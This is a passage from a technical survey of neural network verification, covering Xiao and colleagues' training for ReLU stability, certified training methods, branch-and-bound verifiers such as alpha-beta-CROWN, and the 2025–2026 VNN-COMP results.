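Anderson and colleagues report that a few rounds of this can speed up Gurobi by orders of magnitude on verification problems for MNIST networks. Their tightness guarantee covers one ReLU at a time and assumes that its inputs vary independently within their bounds. In deeper layers, the inputs are outputs of other ReLUs and depend on each other, so the relaxed problem for a whole network can still be loose, and the solver has to split.

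## Training networks that are easier to verify: Xiao and colleagues

How a network was trained had a large effect on MIPVerify's speed, even when the architecture stayed the same. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) built on this observation in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They kept MIPVerify as the verifier and trained networks to make each query easier to answer.

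Xiao and colleagues measured robustness at fixed radii and did not compute minimum adversarial distortions. Their speed-ups therefore apply to a single yes-or-no query and may not fully carry over to the search for the closest adversarial example. Each network is trained for one radius. If an image is robust at that radius, its closest adversarial example lies further out, where many more ReLUs may be unstable, as Tjeng and colleagues had seen.

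Most of the MNIST experiments use the small convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues had also verified. Xiao and colleagues trained all their networks adversarially and added four techniques, one after another.

### Sparse weights

A network is sparse if many of its weights are exactly zero. Each zero weight removes one term from the sums in the verifier's linear programs. The last hidden layer of the small network has 100 units that each receive 1,568 values, so its equations contain 156,800 terms. If 95% of the weights were zero, 7,840 terms would remain. If every weight leading out of a unit were zero, the unit would drop out of the program. Smaller programs speed up both the computation of bounds and the search.

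Xiao and colleagues used two standard techniques to make the weights sparse. The first, L1 regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss equal to a small constant times the sum of the absolute values of all weights. This penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same strength, whatever its size, so weights that contribute little shrink almost to zero. They chose the largest constant that did not reduce test accuracy, which was 0.00002 on MNIST and 0.00001 on CIFAR-10. They then set every weight smaller than 0.001 in absolute value to exactly zero.

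Adversarial training already makes weights somewhat sparse, and a linear model shows why. Suppose the model has three inputs with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and each input may change by up to 0.1. An attacker who raises the two inputs with positive weights and lowers the other can increase the output by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.1. In any linear model, the worst-case change is the allowed input change times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against the worst case penalises the same sum as L1 regularisation. Xiao and colleagues also saw many sparse layers in adversarially trained ReLU networks, but the networks were not sparse enough to verify quickly.

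### Removing ReLUs that rarely change state

The third technique, ReLU pruning, removes ReLUs that rarely switch between active and inactive. Xiao and colleagues counted how many training images activated each ReLU. If fewer than 10% activated it, they replaced the ReLU with zero. If fewer than 10% left it inactive, they replaced it with the identity, h = z. In both cases the unit becomes linear and never needs a case split.

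Unlike MIPVerify's own check for stable ReLUs, pruning slightly alters the network, because a pruned ReLU may still have switched between active and inactive on some images. The proofs then hold for the pruned network, so that is the one people have to use.

The table gives results on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. Each row adds one technique to the row above. "Setup" is the average time MIPVerify took to compute bounds and build the mixed-integer program, and "search" is the average time it took to solve the program.

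| Training | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Setup (s) | Search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 651 | 2,970 |
| + L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 79 | 21.99 |
| + zeroing small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 19 | 11.71 |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 10 | 6.43 |

The first row had different test conditions from the others. Because verification was so slow, Xiao and colleagues checked only the first 100 images and allowed 3,600 seconds for each. In the other rows, they checked all 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds each. A check that times out is counted as taking the full limit, so the average in those rows can't exceed 120 seconds, however hard the network is to verify. The fall from 2,970 seconds to 22 therefore isn't a valid measure of the speed-up.

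The provable accuracies are more informative. On the first network, MIPVerify had thirty times as long per image but proved only 19 of the 100 images robust. It found adversarial examples for 4 and timed out on the other 77. The standard error for a sample of 100 images is about four percentage points, far too small to explain the rise from 19% to 82%.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain from sparsity to smaller linear programs, but their counts suggest that L1 regularisation also helps by reducing the number of unstable ReLUs, which it cut by two thirds. Smaller weights narrow the range of values that can enter a ReLU. Zeroing the small weights left that number almost unchanged, yet it roughly halved the search time and cut the setup time to a quarter. That gain must come almost entirely from the smaller programs.

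### A loss for unstable ReLUs

The fourth technique penalises unstable ReLUs during training. For pre-activation bounds l and u, the product sign(u) × sign(l) is 1 if the ReLU is stable and −1 if it is unstable. The obvious aim would be to maximise this product over all ReLUs.

Training can't use the product of the signs directly, because training follows the slope of the loss and this product is flat except for jumps where a bound crosses zero. With bounds of −1 and 1, the product is −1. If a small change to the weights lowers the upper bound to 0.5, or even to 0.01, the product is still −1 and doesn't reflect the improvement.

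Xiao and colleagues replaced the product with a smooth function, which they call the RS loss (for ReLU stability):

−tanh(1 + u·l)

Tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Training minimises the loss, so the term has a minus sign, which gives stable ReLUs a low loss.

| Lower bound l | Upper bound u | u·l | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.995 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.762 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
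| −2 | 2 | −4 | 0.995 |

The formula also pushes a ReLU towards the state it is closer to. The loss changes with the lower bound l at a rate proportional to the upper bound u, and with u at a rate proportional to l. If the bounds are −1 and 3, the pull on the lower bound is therefore three times as strong as on the upper bound. The lower bound is also nearer zero, so the ReLU tends to become always active.

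The loss acts mainly on ReLUs that a modest change could stabilise, because its slope is small for those far from stable. With bounds of −1 and 1, the slope with respect to either bound has size 1; with bounds of −2 and 2, it is only about 0.02. Xiao and colleagues sum this loss over all ReLUs, multiply the total by a small constant and add the result to the training loss. A larger constant gives fewer unstable ReLUs but leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

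### Bounds that are fast enough for training

Computing the loss requires l and u for every ReLU at every training step. Linear programs would be far too slow, so Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic. It consists of matrix multiplications, which are fast and let the training algorithm calculate how each weight affects each bound. Its bounds are never too narrow, so the loss penalises every unstable ReLU, as well as some stable ones whose interval bounds are too loose to prove they are stable.

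This happens more often in deeper layers. In the third layer of the pruned MNIST network, MIPVerify found an average of 32 unstable ReLUs, while interval arithmetic counted 70. Xiao and colleagues improved the method and illustrate it with a small network whose input x lies between 0 and 1:

- h1 = max(0, x + 2)
- h2 = max(0, −x + 2)
- output y = h1 + h2

Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a range of 2 to 3 for h1 and 1 to 2 for h2, and therefore 3 to 5 for y. But neither ReLU's input can fall below 1, so both ReLUs are always active and output their inputs unchanged. This means y = (x + 2) + (−x + 2), which is exactly 4 for every allowed x.

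The improved version does this throughout the network. Wherever a ReLU is provably active, it multiplies together the weights before and after that ReLU and expresses the later value in terms of the earlier layer, so that terms can cancel. It uses ordinary intervals for the remaining ReLUs. In the third layer of the pruned network, it reduced the count from 70 to 43, while the true count was 32.

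This takes more memory because it requires multiplying whole weight matrices together. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues could train on only 16 images at a time instead of 128, and for their larger networks they had to go back to ordinary interval arithmetic. The extra precision made almost no difference to provable accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. At 0.2, provable accuracy was 89.79% when they trained with the improved bounds. With ordinary bounds it was 85.54%, lower than the 86.45% they got without any stability loss.

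### Speed gained and accuracy lost

The table compares networks that used the first three techniques with networks that also used the stability loss. Each cell gives the figure without the loss, then the figure with it.

| Dataset and radius | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% / 98.68% | 91.58% / 94.33% | 278 / 101 | 6.43 / 0.49 |
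| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% / 98.10% | 86.45% / 89.79% | 198 / 108 | 9.41 / 1.13 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% / 97.33% | 77.99% / 80.68% | 161 / 102 | 11.80 / 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% / 61.12% | 45.53% / 45.93% | 360 / 234 | 21.75 / 13.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% / 40.45% | 7.09% / 20.27% | 666 / 54 | 82.91 / 22.33 |

On MNIST, the search became 4 to 13 times faster and test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. At radius 0.1, with about four times as much weight on the stability loss, the search was 65 times faster than without that loss, but test accuracy fell by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the search became 1.6 to 3.7 times faster.

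These ratios leave out setup time, which Xiao and colleagues report separately. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, setup took 9.6 seconds without the stability loss and 5.0 with it, and the average total time fell from 16.0 seconds to 5.5, a factor of about three. Across the table's five rows, total time fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The search was no longer the slowest part of verification on most of these networks.

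The rise in provable accuracy on MNIST may come entirely from fewer time-outs. For the network trained without the stability loss, MIPVerify proved 91.58% of the images robust at a radius of 0.1 and found adversarial examples for 5.55%, so the true adversarial accuracy was between 91.58% and 94.45%. For the network trained with the loss, it was between 94.33% and 94.38%. This range lies within the first, so the two networks may be equally robust.

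On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network trained with the stability loss has higher provable accuracy but may be less robust than the one trained without it. The stability loss nearly tripled provable accuracy, from 7.09% to 20.27%, but lowered test accuracy by ten percentage points and accuracy under attack from 31.28% to 26.78%. The true adversarial accuracy could be as high as 31.28% without the stability loss but is at most 22.74% with it, because MIPVerify found adversarial examples for the rest. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs. A network with only 54 of them may be too close to linear to separate the classes well.

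Larger networks remained difficult to verify. Xiao and colleagues trained a version with six hidden layers, which has 48,064 ReLUs on MNIST, and ran MIPVerify on the first 1,000 images. At a radius of 0.1, MIPVerify reached a result for all of them and proved 95.60% robust. At 0.3, it proved only 59.60% robust, compared with 80.68% for the small network, and timed out on 24.1%. Under attack, the larger network looked slightly more robust than the small one (93.25% against 92.05%), so its low proven figure mostly reflects the difficulty of verifying it. The larger network had about 250 unstable ReLUs per image at 0.3, and setup alone took nearly three minutes.

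Xiao and colleagues also report that some searches took a long time even though few ReLUs were unstable, and they leave open what else makes a network hard to verify.

### Networks that already exist

One objection is that this approach can't help anyone who needs to verify an already trained network. A regulator with a finished collision-avoidance network, for instance, would have to ask its makers to train another one.

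Xiao and colleagues reply that their techniques are universal, meaning that one can add them to any training procedure and they should help any exact verifier, especially one based on linear programs. They contrast this with the incomplete verifiers of the time, most of which worked well only on networks trained specifically for them. When Raghunathan and colleagues applied their verifier to a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, it proved less than 10% of the images robust, and Wong and Kolter's verifier did equally badly on a network trained with Raghunathan and colleagues' method. Having fewer unstable ReLUs should help incomplete verifiers too, since unstable ReLUs are the main source of over-approximation in those verifiers.

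The reply shows that the techniques don't tie a developer to one verifier, but it doesn't answer the objection about finished networks. Two of the techniques partly answer it, because a developer can zero small weights and prune ReLUs without retraining. Even then, the proofs are about the modified network, and most of the speed-up in the MNIST experiment needed L1 regularisation first. Xiao and colleagues also support the universality claim more by argument than by tests, since they used only adversarial training and only MIPVerify.

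The objection matters much less for a developer who has not yet trained the network, because they can choose a training method that makes it easier to verify. On MNIST, this reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Stability without bounds

A later method drops the bounds from stability training. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) criticise the stability loss for depending on bounds at one radius, since the bounds shift when the radius changes. Their method searches near each training image for a second input on which the ReLUs behave as differently as possible. The search works like an adversarial attack, but most of its objective concerns the hidden layers rather than the label.

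For each layer, they compare the values entering the ReLUs on the two inputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list of values is a positive multiple of the other. If two ReLUs receive 1 and 0.5 on the original image and 1 and −0.5 on the other input, the second ReLU has changed state and the similarity falls to 0.6. Training then raises the similarity. The search finds only real changes of state, but it can miss some. Interval arithmetic catches all of them, along with some that can't happen.

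Liu and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and ran alpha-beta-CROWN, a newer exact verifier, on 1,000 images with a 120-second limit. The table gives the percentage of images the verifier proved robust. The figures for the combination are derived from the changes they report.

| Network and training | Test accuracy | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
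| 0.17 million weights, stability loss | 99.2% | 96.9% | 71.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.17 million weights, consistency | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.8% | 47.4% |
| 0.17 million weights, both | 96.4% | 93.1% | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| 1.9 million weights, stability loss | 99.3% | 86.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| 1.9 million weights, consistency | 99.0% | 96.6% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| 1.9 million weights, both | 98.8% | 96.6% | 88.5% | 38.9% |

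The consistency method did better than the stability loss in almost every comparison, and Liu and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 450% over other training methods. But their version of the stability loss was probably much weaker than the original. With it, only 1.4% of the smaller network's ReLUs were stable at a radius of 0.3, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 3.9% of the images robust. At the same radius, Xiao and colleagues had about 98% stable ReLUs and 80.68% provable accuracy, with an older verifier and apparently the same architecture. Their network was also less accurate on unaltered images (97.33% against 99.2%), which suggests they used a stronger penalty or more pruning.

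ReLU stability is also useful outside robustness verification. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) deals with networks that stand in for a more complicated model inside a larger mixed-integer program, where each unstable ReLU also adds a 0-or-1 variable. The paper proposes a penalty on each ReLU's average distance from stability and presents it as a related alternative to the 2018 loss.

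### Training on the interval bounds themselves

Certified training had already produced better results on CIFAR-10 than Xiao and colleagues did. At 2/255, they list 53.89% for Wong and colleagues and 45.93% for their own method. The same year, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) obtained better results on most benchmarks with a simpler method, described in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They used interval arithmetic to bound the output scores and trained the network to give the right answer even for the worst combination of those bounds.

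Suppose the interval bounds put the correct label's score between 4 and 6 and another label's between 2 and 5. In the worst case, the correct label scores 4 and the other scores 5, so training treats the image as misclassified, even if no single input produces both scores. Training reduces the resulting loss both by making the network more robust and by tightening its interval bounds.

Interval bounds are very loose on an untrained network, and using them from the start makes training unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with a radius of zero and the ordinary loss, then slowly increase both the radius and the weight of the worst-case loss. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for Wong and colleagues' certified training.

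Gowal and colleagues then checked the networks with MIPVerify's formulation, allowing ten minutes per image. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, they proved 91.95% of the images robust. Interval arithmetic alone had already proved 91.79%, so the exact solver added only 16 of the 10,000 images. But on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the solver raised the proved share from 44.12% to 50.02%.

Training has therefore reduced the work left for an exact verifier. The interval bounds on Gowal and colleagues' MNIST network at 0.3 certify more images in a fraction of a second than MIPVerify could prove robust on Xiao and colleagues' networks with two minutes per image. Gowal and colleagues' networks were up to several times larger, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy, but the small gap between the interval bounds and the exact solver's results has to come from training.

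### Provable accuracy in 2026

More recent methods combine interval training with adversarial training. Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss and attacks underestimate it, so a weighted mixture can come closer to the true value than either. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a separate "teacher" network adversarially. The network they want to verify, the "student", then learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on the original image, even when the student's input is an adversarial example. A second loss term keeps the student's interval bounds tight.

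The results are sensitive to the balance between the two parts. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Melis and colleagues varied the weight of the interval loss between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering the weight raised test accuracy. It also raised provable accuracy at first, but below a certain point provable accuracy fell steeply.

The table gives provable accuracies from 2018 and 2026. The networks, verifiers and time limits differ, so the increases don't come from training alone.

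| Dataset and radius | Xiao and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues | Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.33% | 97.77% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 80.68% | 91.95% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.93% | 50.02% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.27% | 32.04% | 35.84% |

Training for verification still lowers accuracy, especially at the larger CIFAR-10 radius, where the student classified 53.69% of unaltered images correctly and its teacher 73.55%. Under attack, the teacher was also more accurate, with 41.99% correct compared with the student's 36.69%. But alpha-beta-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove any of the first ten images robust on any of the teachers. Melis and colleagues put the teachers' provable accuracy at about zero. Ten images are too few to be sure of this, because a network with a provable accuracy of 20% would still fail on all ten about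 one time in ten. The gap between students and teachers is still large, and it confirms on newer networks what Xiao and colleagues had found with their first one.

The best figure Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, for SortNet, which doesn't use ReLUs. Its architecture prevents any output score from changing by more than the input does, so the top score's lead over the next gives a proven safe radius without a search. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which describes another distillation method, leaves this benchmark out of its comparison of recent gains because such architectures have long had the best results on it.

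Progress with ReLU networks at this radius has been slow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned four methods with the same procedure and found that plain interval training still gave some of the best combinations of test accuracy and provable accuracy. Melis and colleagues list 35.28% for well-tuned interval training, only about half a percentage point below their own method.

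Published figures are probably also slightly too high. According to Kaulen and colleagues, researchers commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images, then report accuracy on the same images. When Kaulen's team tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method.

Verifying such networks still takes a lot of computation. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify the networks from one training method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. With a limit of 100 seconds, they needed 227 hours, and the comparison between training methods gave the same result. They recommend that researchers design training methods that produce networks needing less computation to verify, instead of relying on ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust.

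## Branch and bound on graphics processors: alpha-beta-CROWN and the verification competitions

Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier used to compute many of the recent figures for certified training, works by branch and bound. It divides a query into smaller parts, computes a bound for each part, and discards the parts it can prove safe. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed that Reluplex and Planet already worked this way, and they used the observation to build a faster solver.

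### Older solvers as branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues first put every query into the same form by adding a final unit to the network, whose output f is positive whenever the property holds. For example, when checking robustness against one wrong label, they define f as the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score. The property then holds if the smallest value of f over all allowed inputs is positive.

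The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a part of the problem that is still open. At the start, this is the whole problem.
2. Split it in two, either by fixing a ReLU as active in one half and inactive in the other, or by halving the range of one input.
3. For each half, compute a lower bound on f from a relaxed problem, and run the network on a few inputs from that half.
4. If one of those inputs makes f negative, it is a counterexample and the search ends. If the lower bound is positive, discard the half. Otherwise keep it for further splitting.

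If no parts remain, the property holds.

Reluplex and Planet both split on ReLUs. Reluplex searches for a counterexample through its repairs and gets its bounds from the loose limits on each ReLU's input and output. Planet's triangles give it tighter bounds, but it doesn't test any inputs during the search, so it finds a counterexample only after it has fixed every ReLU. A mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi also follows the four steps and gets its bound from its relaxed linear program.

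Once the solvers were in the same form, Bunel and colleagues could swap parts between them. Planet builds one approximation of the network and keeps it for the whole search, whereas their solver recomputes the pre-activation bounds of every ReLU after each split. Their solver also splits on inputs instead of ReLUs. To choose an input, it quickly estimates the bounds that each possible split would give and picks the split with the best estimate. They call this version BaBSB.

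Each solver in the comparison ran on a single processor core, with a limit of two hours per property. On Ehlers's small vehicle-collision network, most solvers finished every property in about 10 seconds. Their results differed much more on the 188 properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Reluplex, the best of the older tools, solved 149 of them (79.26%) within two hours, while BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour. BaBSB took about a hundredth of the time to solve the same share as Reluplex.

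BaBSB was faster overall even though it spent far longer on each part of the problem:

| Solver | Average time per part |
|---|---|
| BaBSB | 1.81 seconds |
| The same solver, splitting on ReLUs | 1.69 seconds |
| Reluplex | 0.30 seconds |
| Gurobi with Planet's bounds | 0.017 seconds |
| Planet | 0.0015 seconds |

Planet processed a part about 1,200 times faster than BaBSB, but its bounds were so much looser that it needed far more parts. The second solver in the table is the most direct comparison, because it splits on ReLUs and uses triangles just as Planet does. It did much better than Planet, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to the recomputed bounds. The quick estimates then cut the number of parts by another factor of ten. Splitting on inputs made little difference by itself, but it made those estimates possible.

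Input splitting suits aircraft networks with five inputs, but halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a digit image once gives 2^784 parts. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes input splitting as inefficient when there are many inputs and splitting on ReLUs as far more efficient. Bunel and colleagues reached the same conclusion. In their longer follow-up, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, they added a rule for choosing which ReLU to split, which let them verify convolutional networks on which earlier methods had often failed.

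### Passing linear bounds backwards

At 1.81 seconds per part, a search with a million parts takes three weeks. Most of that time is spent solving linear programs. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses the same search but computes its bounds without a linear-programming solver, using the method from *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

The method builds on an earlier incomplete verifier called CROWN, which works backwards from the output to the input. At each layer, CROWN writes a lower bound on f as a weighted sum of that layer's values plus a constant. At the input, the bound has the form a·x + c, where a contains one weight per input. This expression is easy to minimize, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes its own term smaller. For an image x0 and an L-infinity radius ε, the minimum is a·x0 + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in a.

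CROWN replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line. If the ReLU's output h has a negative weight in the current bound, a large h would lower f, so CROWN uses an upper limit on h, the sloping top side of Planet's triangle. If the weight is positive, it uses a lower limit, h ≥ αz, where z is the ReLU's input and α is any number from 0 to 1.

Bunel and colleagues illustrate verification with a network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between −2 and 2:

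- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = −x1 − x2
- h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2)
- y = −h1 − h2

The task is to prove that y is always greater than −5. A backward pass does this as follows:

1. Interval arithmetic puts both z1 and z2 between −4 and 4.
2. Both ReLUs have negative weights in y, so the top sides of the triangles apply: h1 ≤ (z1 + 4)/2 and h2 ≤ (z2 + 4)/2.
3. Substituting these gives y ≥ −4 − (z1 + z2)/2.
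4. In terms of the inputs, z1 + z2 is (x1 + x2) + (−x1 − x2), which is 0. So y ≥ −4.

This proves the property without a split. The bound is exact, because y equals −4 when both inputs are 2. Interval arithmetic alone gives y ≥ −8, since it allows h1 and h2 to reach 4 at the same time. The backward pass keeps track of how each ReLU depends on the inputs, so opposite terms can cancel.

### Tuning the slopes

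Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some values give much better bounds than others. For example, Carlini and colleagues write the absolute value as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x. For x between −1 and 1, replacing ReLU(2x) with α·2x gives the lower bound (2α − 1)x, whose minimum is −|2α − 1|. This is −1 when α is 0 or 1, but rises to 0, the true minimum of |x|, when α is 0.5.

In a large network, the best slope for one ReLU depends on the slopes of the others. Alpha-CROWN therefore adjusts all the slopes together by gradient ascent. It calculates how the final bound changes with each slope, moves every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. It can stop after any step because the bound is always valid.

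The same adjustment can improve the pre-activation bounds of earlier layers, which determine the shapes of the triangles. A linear-programming verifier normally computes those bounds beforehand and keeps them fixed while solving the final program, so Wang and colleagues generally get tighter bounds than a typical linear-programming verifier, even though both start from the same triangles.

### Adding the splits through multipliers

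When the search fixes a ReLU as active, the backward pass can replace h with z exactly. The split also restricts the inputs to those with z ≥ 0. CROWN can't use this restriction, so it minimises over all allowed inputs, including those in the other branch. A linear program would include z ≥ 0 as a constraint.

Beta-CROWN includes the branch constraint z ≥ 0 by subtracting β·z from the lower bound, where β is zero or positive. The subtraction cannot raise the bound within the branch, so it remains valid there. But the new bound can have a higher minimum over the full input range than the original.

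Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, lie between −1 and 1, the search has fixed a ReLU with input z = x1 − x2 as active, and the backward pass has given the bound f ≥ 2x1 − x2 + 1.5. The right-hand side has a minimum of −1.5, at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. But z is −2 there, and the branch only contains points where z ≥ 0. Beta-CROWN subtracts β·z from the right-hand side. With β = 1, this leaves x1 + 1.5, which is never below 0.5, so the branch is safe. For a ReLU fixed as inactive, Beta-CROWN adds β·z instead.

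The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, which moves a constraint into the quantity being minimised. Each split has its own β, and the program tunes these multipliers by gradient ascent along with the slopes.

A backward pass consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly and in large batches, so one processor can bound many branches at once. Linear-programming solvers are hard to run this way. On a common set of verification problems for CIFAR-10 photographs, Wang and colleagues report that Beta-CROWN was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs. Part of that speedup comes from the move to a graphics processor. They also report that Beta-CROWN timed out less often than the other complete verifiers they tested. Alpha-beta-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) that year.

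### Why the search is still exact

An approximate bound can only be too low, so the search never discards a branch that contains a counterexample. A loose bound slows the search because it forces another split.

Each split also removes an approximation, since the ReLU becomes exactly linear in both branches. After the search has split every unstable ReLU, f is linear within the branch, and minimizing it under the split conditions is a linear program. By the strong duality theorem, the best multipliers raise the bound to exactly that minimum. If the minimum is positive, the branch is safe, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

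Multipliers also handle branches that contain no inputs. In the two-ReLU network worked through at the start, both ReLUs can be active only if x − 0.2 ≥ 0 and −x − 0.1 ≥ 0, which no x satisfies. Subtracting β times each left-hand side cancels the x terms and adds 0.2β + 0.1β = 0.3β to the bound, so a large enough β makes the bound positive and closes the branch. Plain CROWN may return a negative bound for such a branch, however many ReLUs the search has fixed. Wang and colleagues point out that verifiers based on earlier versions of bound propagation missed many empty branches and needed computationally intensive extra checks to be complete.

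A few steps of gradient ascent may not reach the best multipliers. If a branch still has a negative bound after every ReLU is fixed, the verifier has to keep tuning the multipliers or solve that branch's linear program. It needs at most one such program per branch, and most branches close long before all their ReLUs are fixed.

### Cutting planes and clipping

Later versions of alpha-beta-CROWN tighten the relaxed problem by adding cutting planes, which are linear constraints that every real solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. The constraints that Anderson and colleagues found for weighted sums are cutting planes. Others come from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample has both h1 and h2 active. If a1 and a2 are the 0-or-1 variables of these ReLUs, any counterexample must satisfy a1 + a2 ≤ 1. A relaxed solution with both variables at 0.6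 violates this constraint, so the verifier can exclude it in every other branch.

In 2025, the developers added a method that narrows the input region within each branch. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes how it does this with linear constraints, many of which the backward passes already produce. For instance, if two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a branch requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, neither input can be below 0.5. Clipping both ranges to 0.5–1 tightens the pre-activation bounds throughout the network and needs no external solver. The developers say in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that clipping more than halved total running time on problems about the stability of neural-network controllers. This is their own figure, for a problem type that suited the method.

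Alpha-beta-CROWN hasn't abandoned mixed-integer programming altogether. For smaller networks, it still uses the formulation of Tjeng and colleagues, with tighter bounds from alpha-CROWN.

### The rules of the competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to at most six hours. A benchmark with 200 images can therefore allow about 108 seconds per image, while researchers often allow 1,000 seconds when they evaluate certified training.

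The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, most teams chose a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a time-out earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Speed within the time limit doesn't affect the score. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, whether the benchmark has 12 instances or 1,080.

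The correct answer is often unknown in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), explains that the organisers tightened this check, so that a counterexample just outside the permitted input region no longer counts.

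Participants vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks that at least half the participants vote for form the regular track, and the rest form a smaller extended track.

### Results in 2026

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The table shows the top five of the 13 tools and SuperSimple, which came ninth. "Penalties" counts wrong answers and missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
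|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN had also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. In 2026 it also solved all 245 instances of the extended track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the new tool Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines several known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the previous year, the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

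SuperSimple, designed as a minimal baseline that never branches, gives an idea of how much branching contributes. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN, and stops if neither produces a proof. It found 85% as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Some of that gap has other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and returned results on only 17 benchmarks. Still, attacks find most of the counterexamples, and proving that none exists is harder.

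The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. The competition used the same ten properties as Katz and colleagues, 186 instances in total, and allowed 116 seconds per instance. Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all of them, including those on which Reluplex had timed out.

### What the best tool couldn't solve

Alpha-beta-CROWN left 209 instances of the regular track unsolved, and 190 of them came from five image-classification benchmarks:

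| Benchmark | Networks | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, about 70,000 parameters, radius 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual networks, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| CORA | 7 layers of 250 units, 0.6 to 1.1 million parameters | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
| TinyImageNet | residual network, 3.6 million parameters | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
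| Challenging certified training | convolutional networks, radii 1/255 to 8/255 | 360 seconds on average | 38 of 60 |

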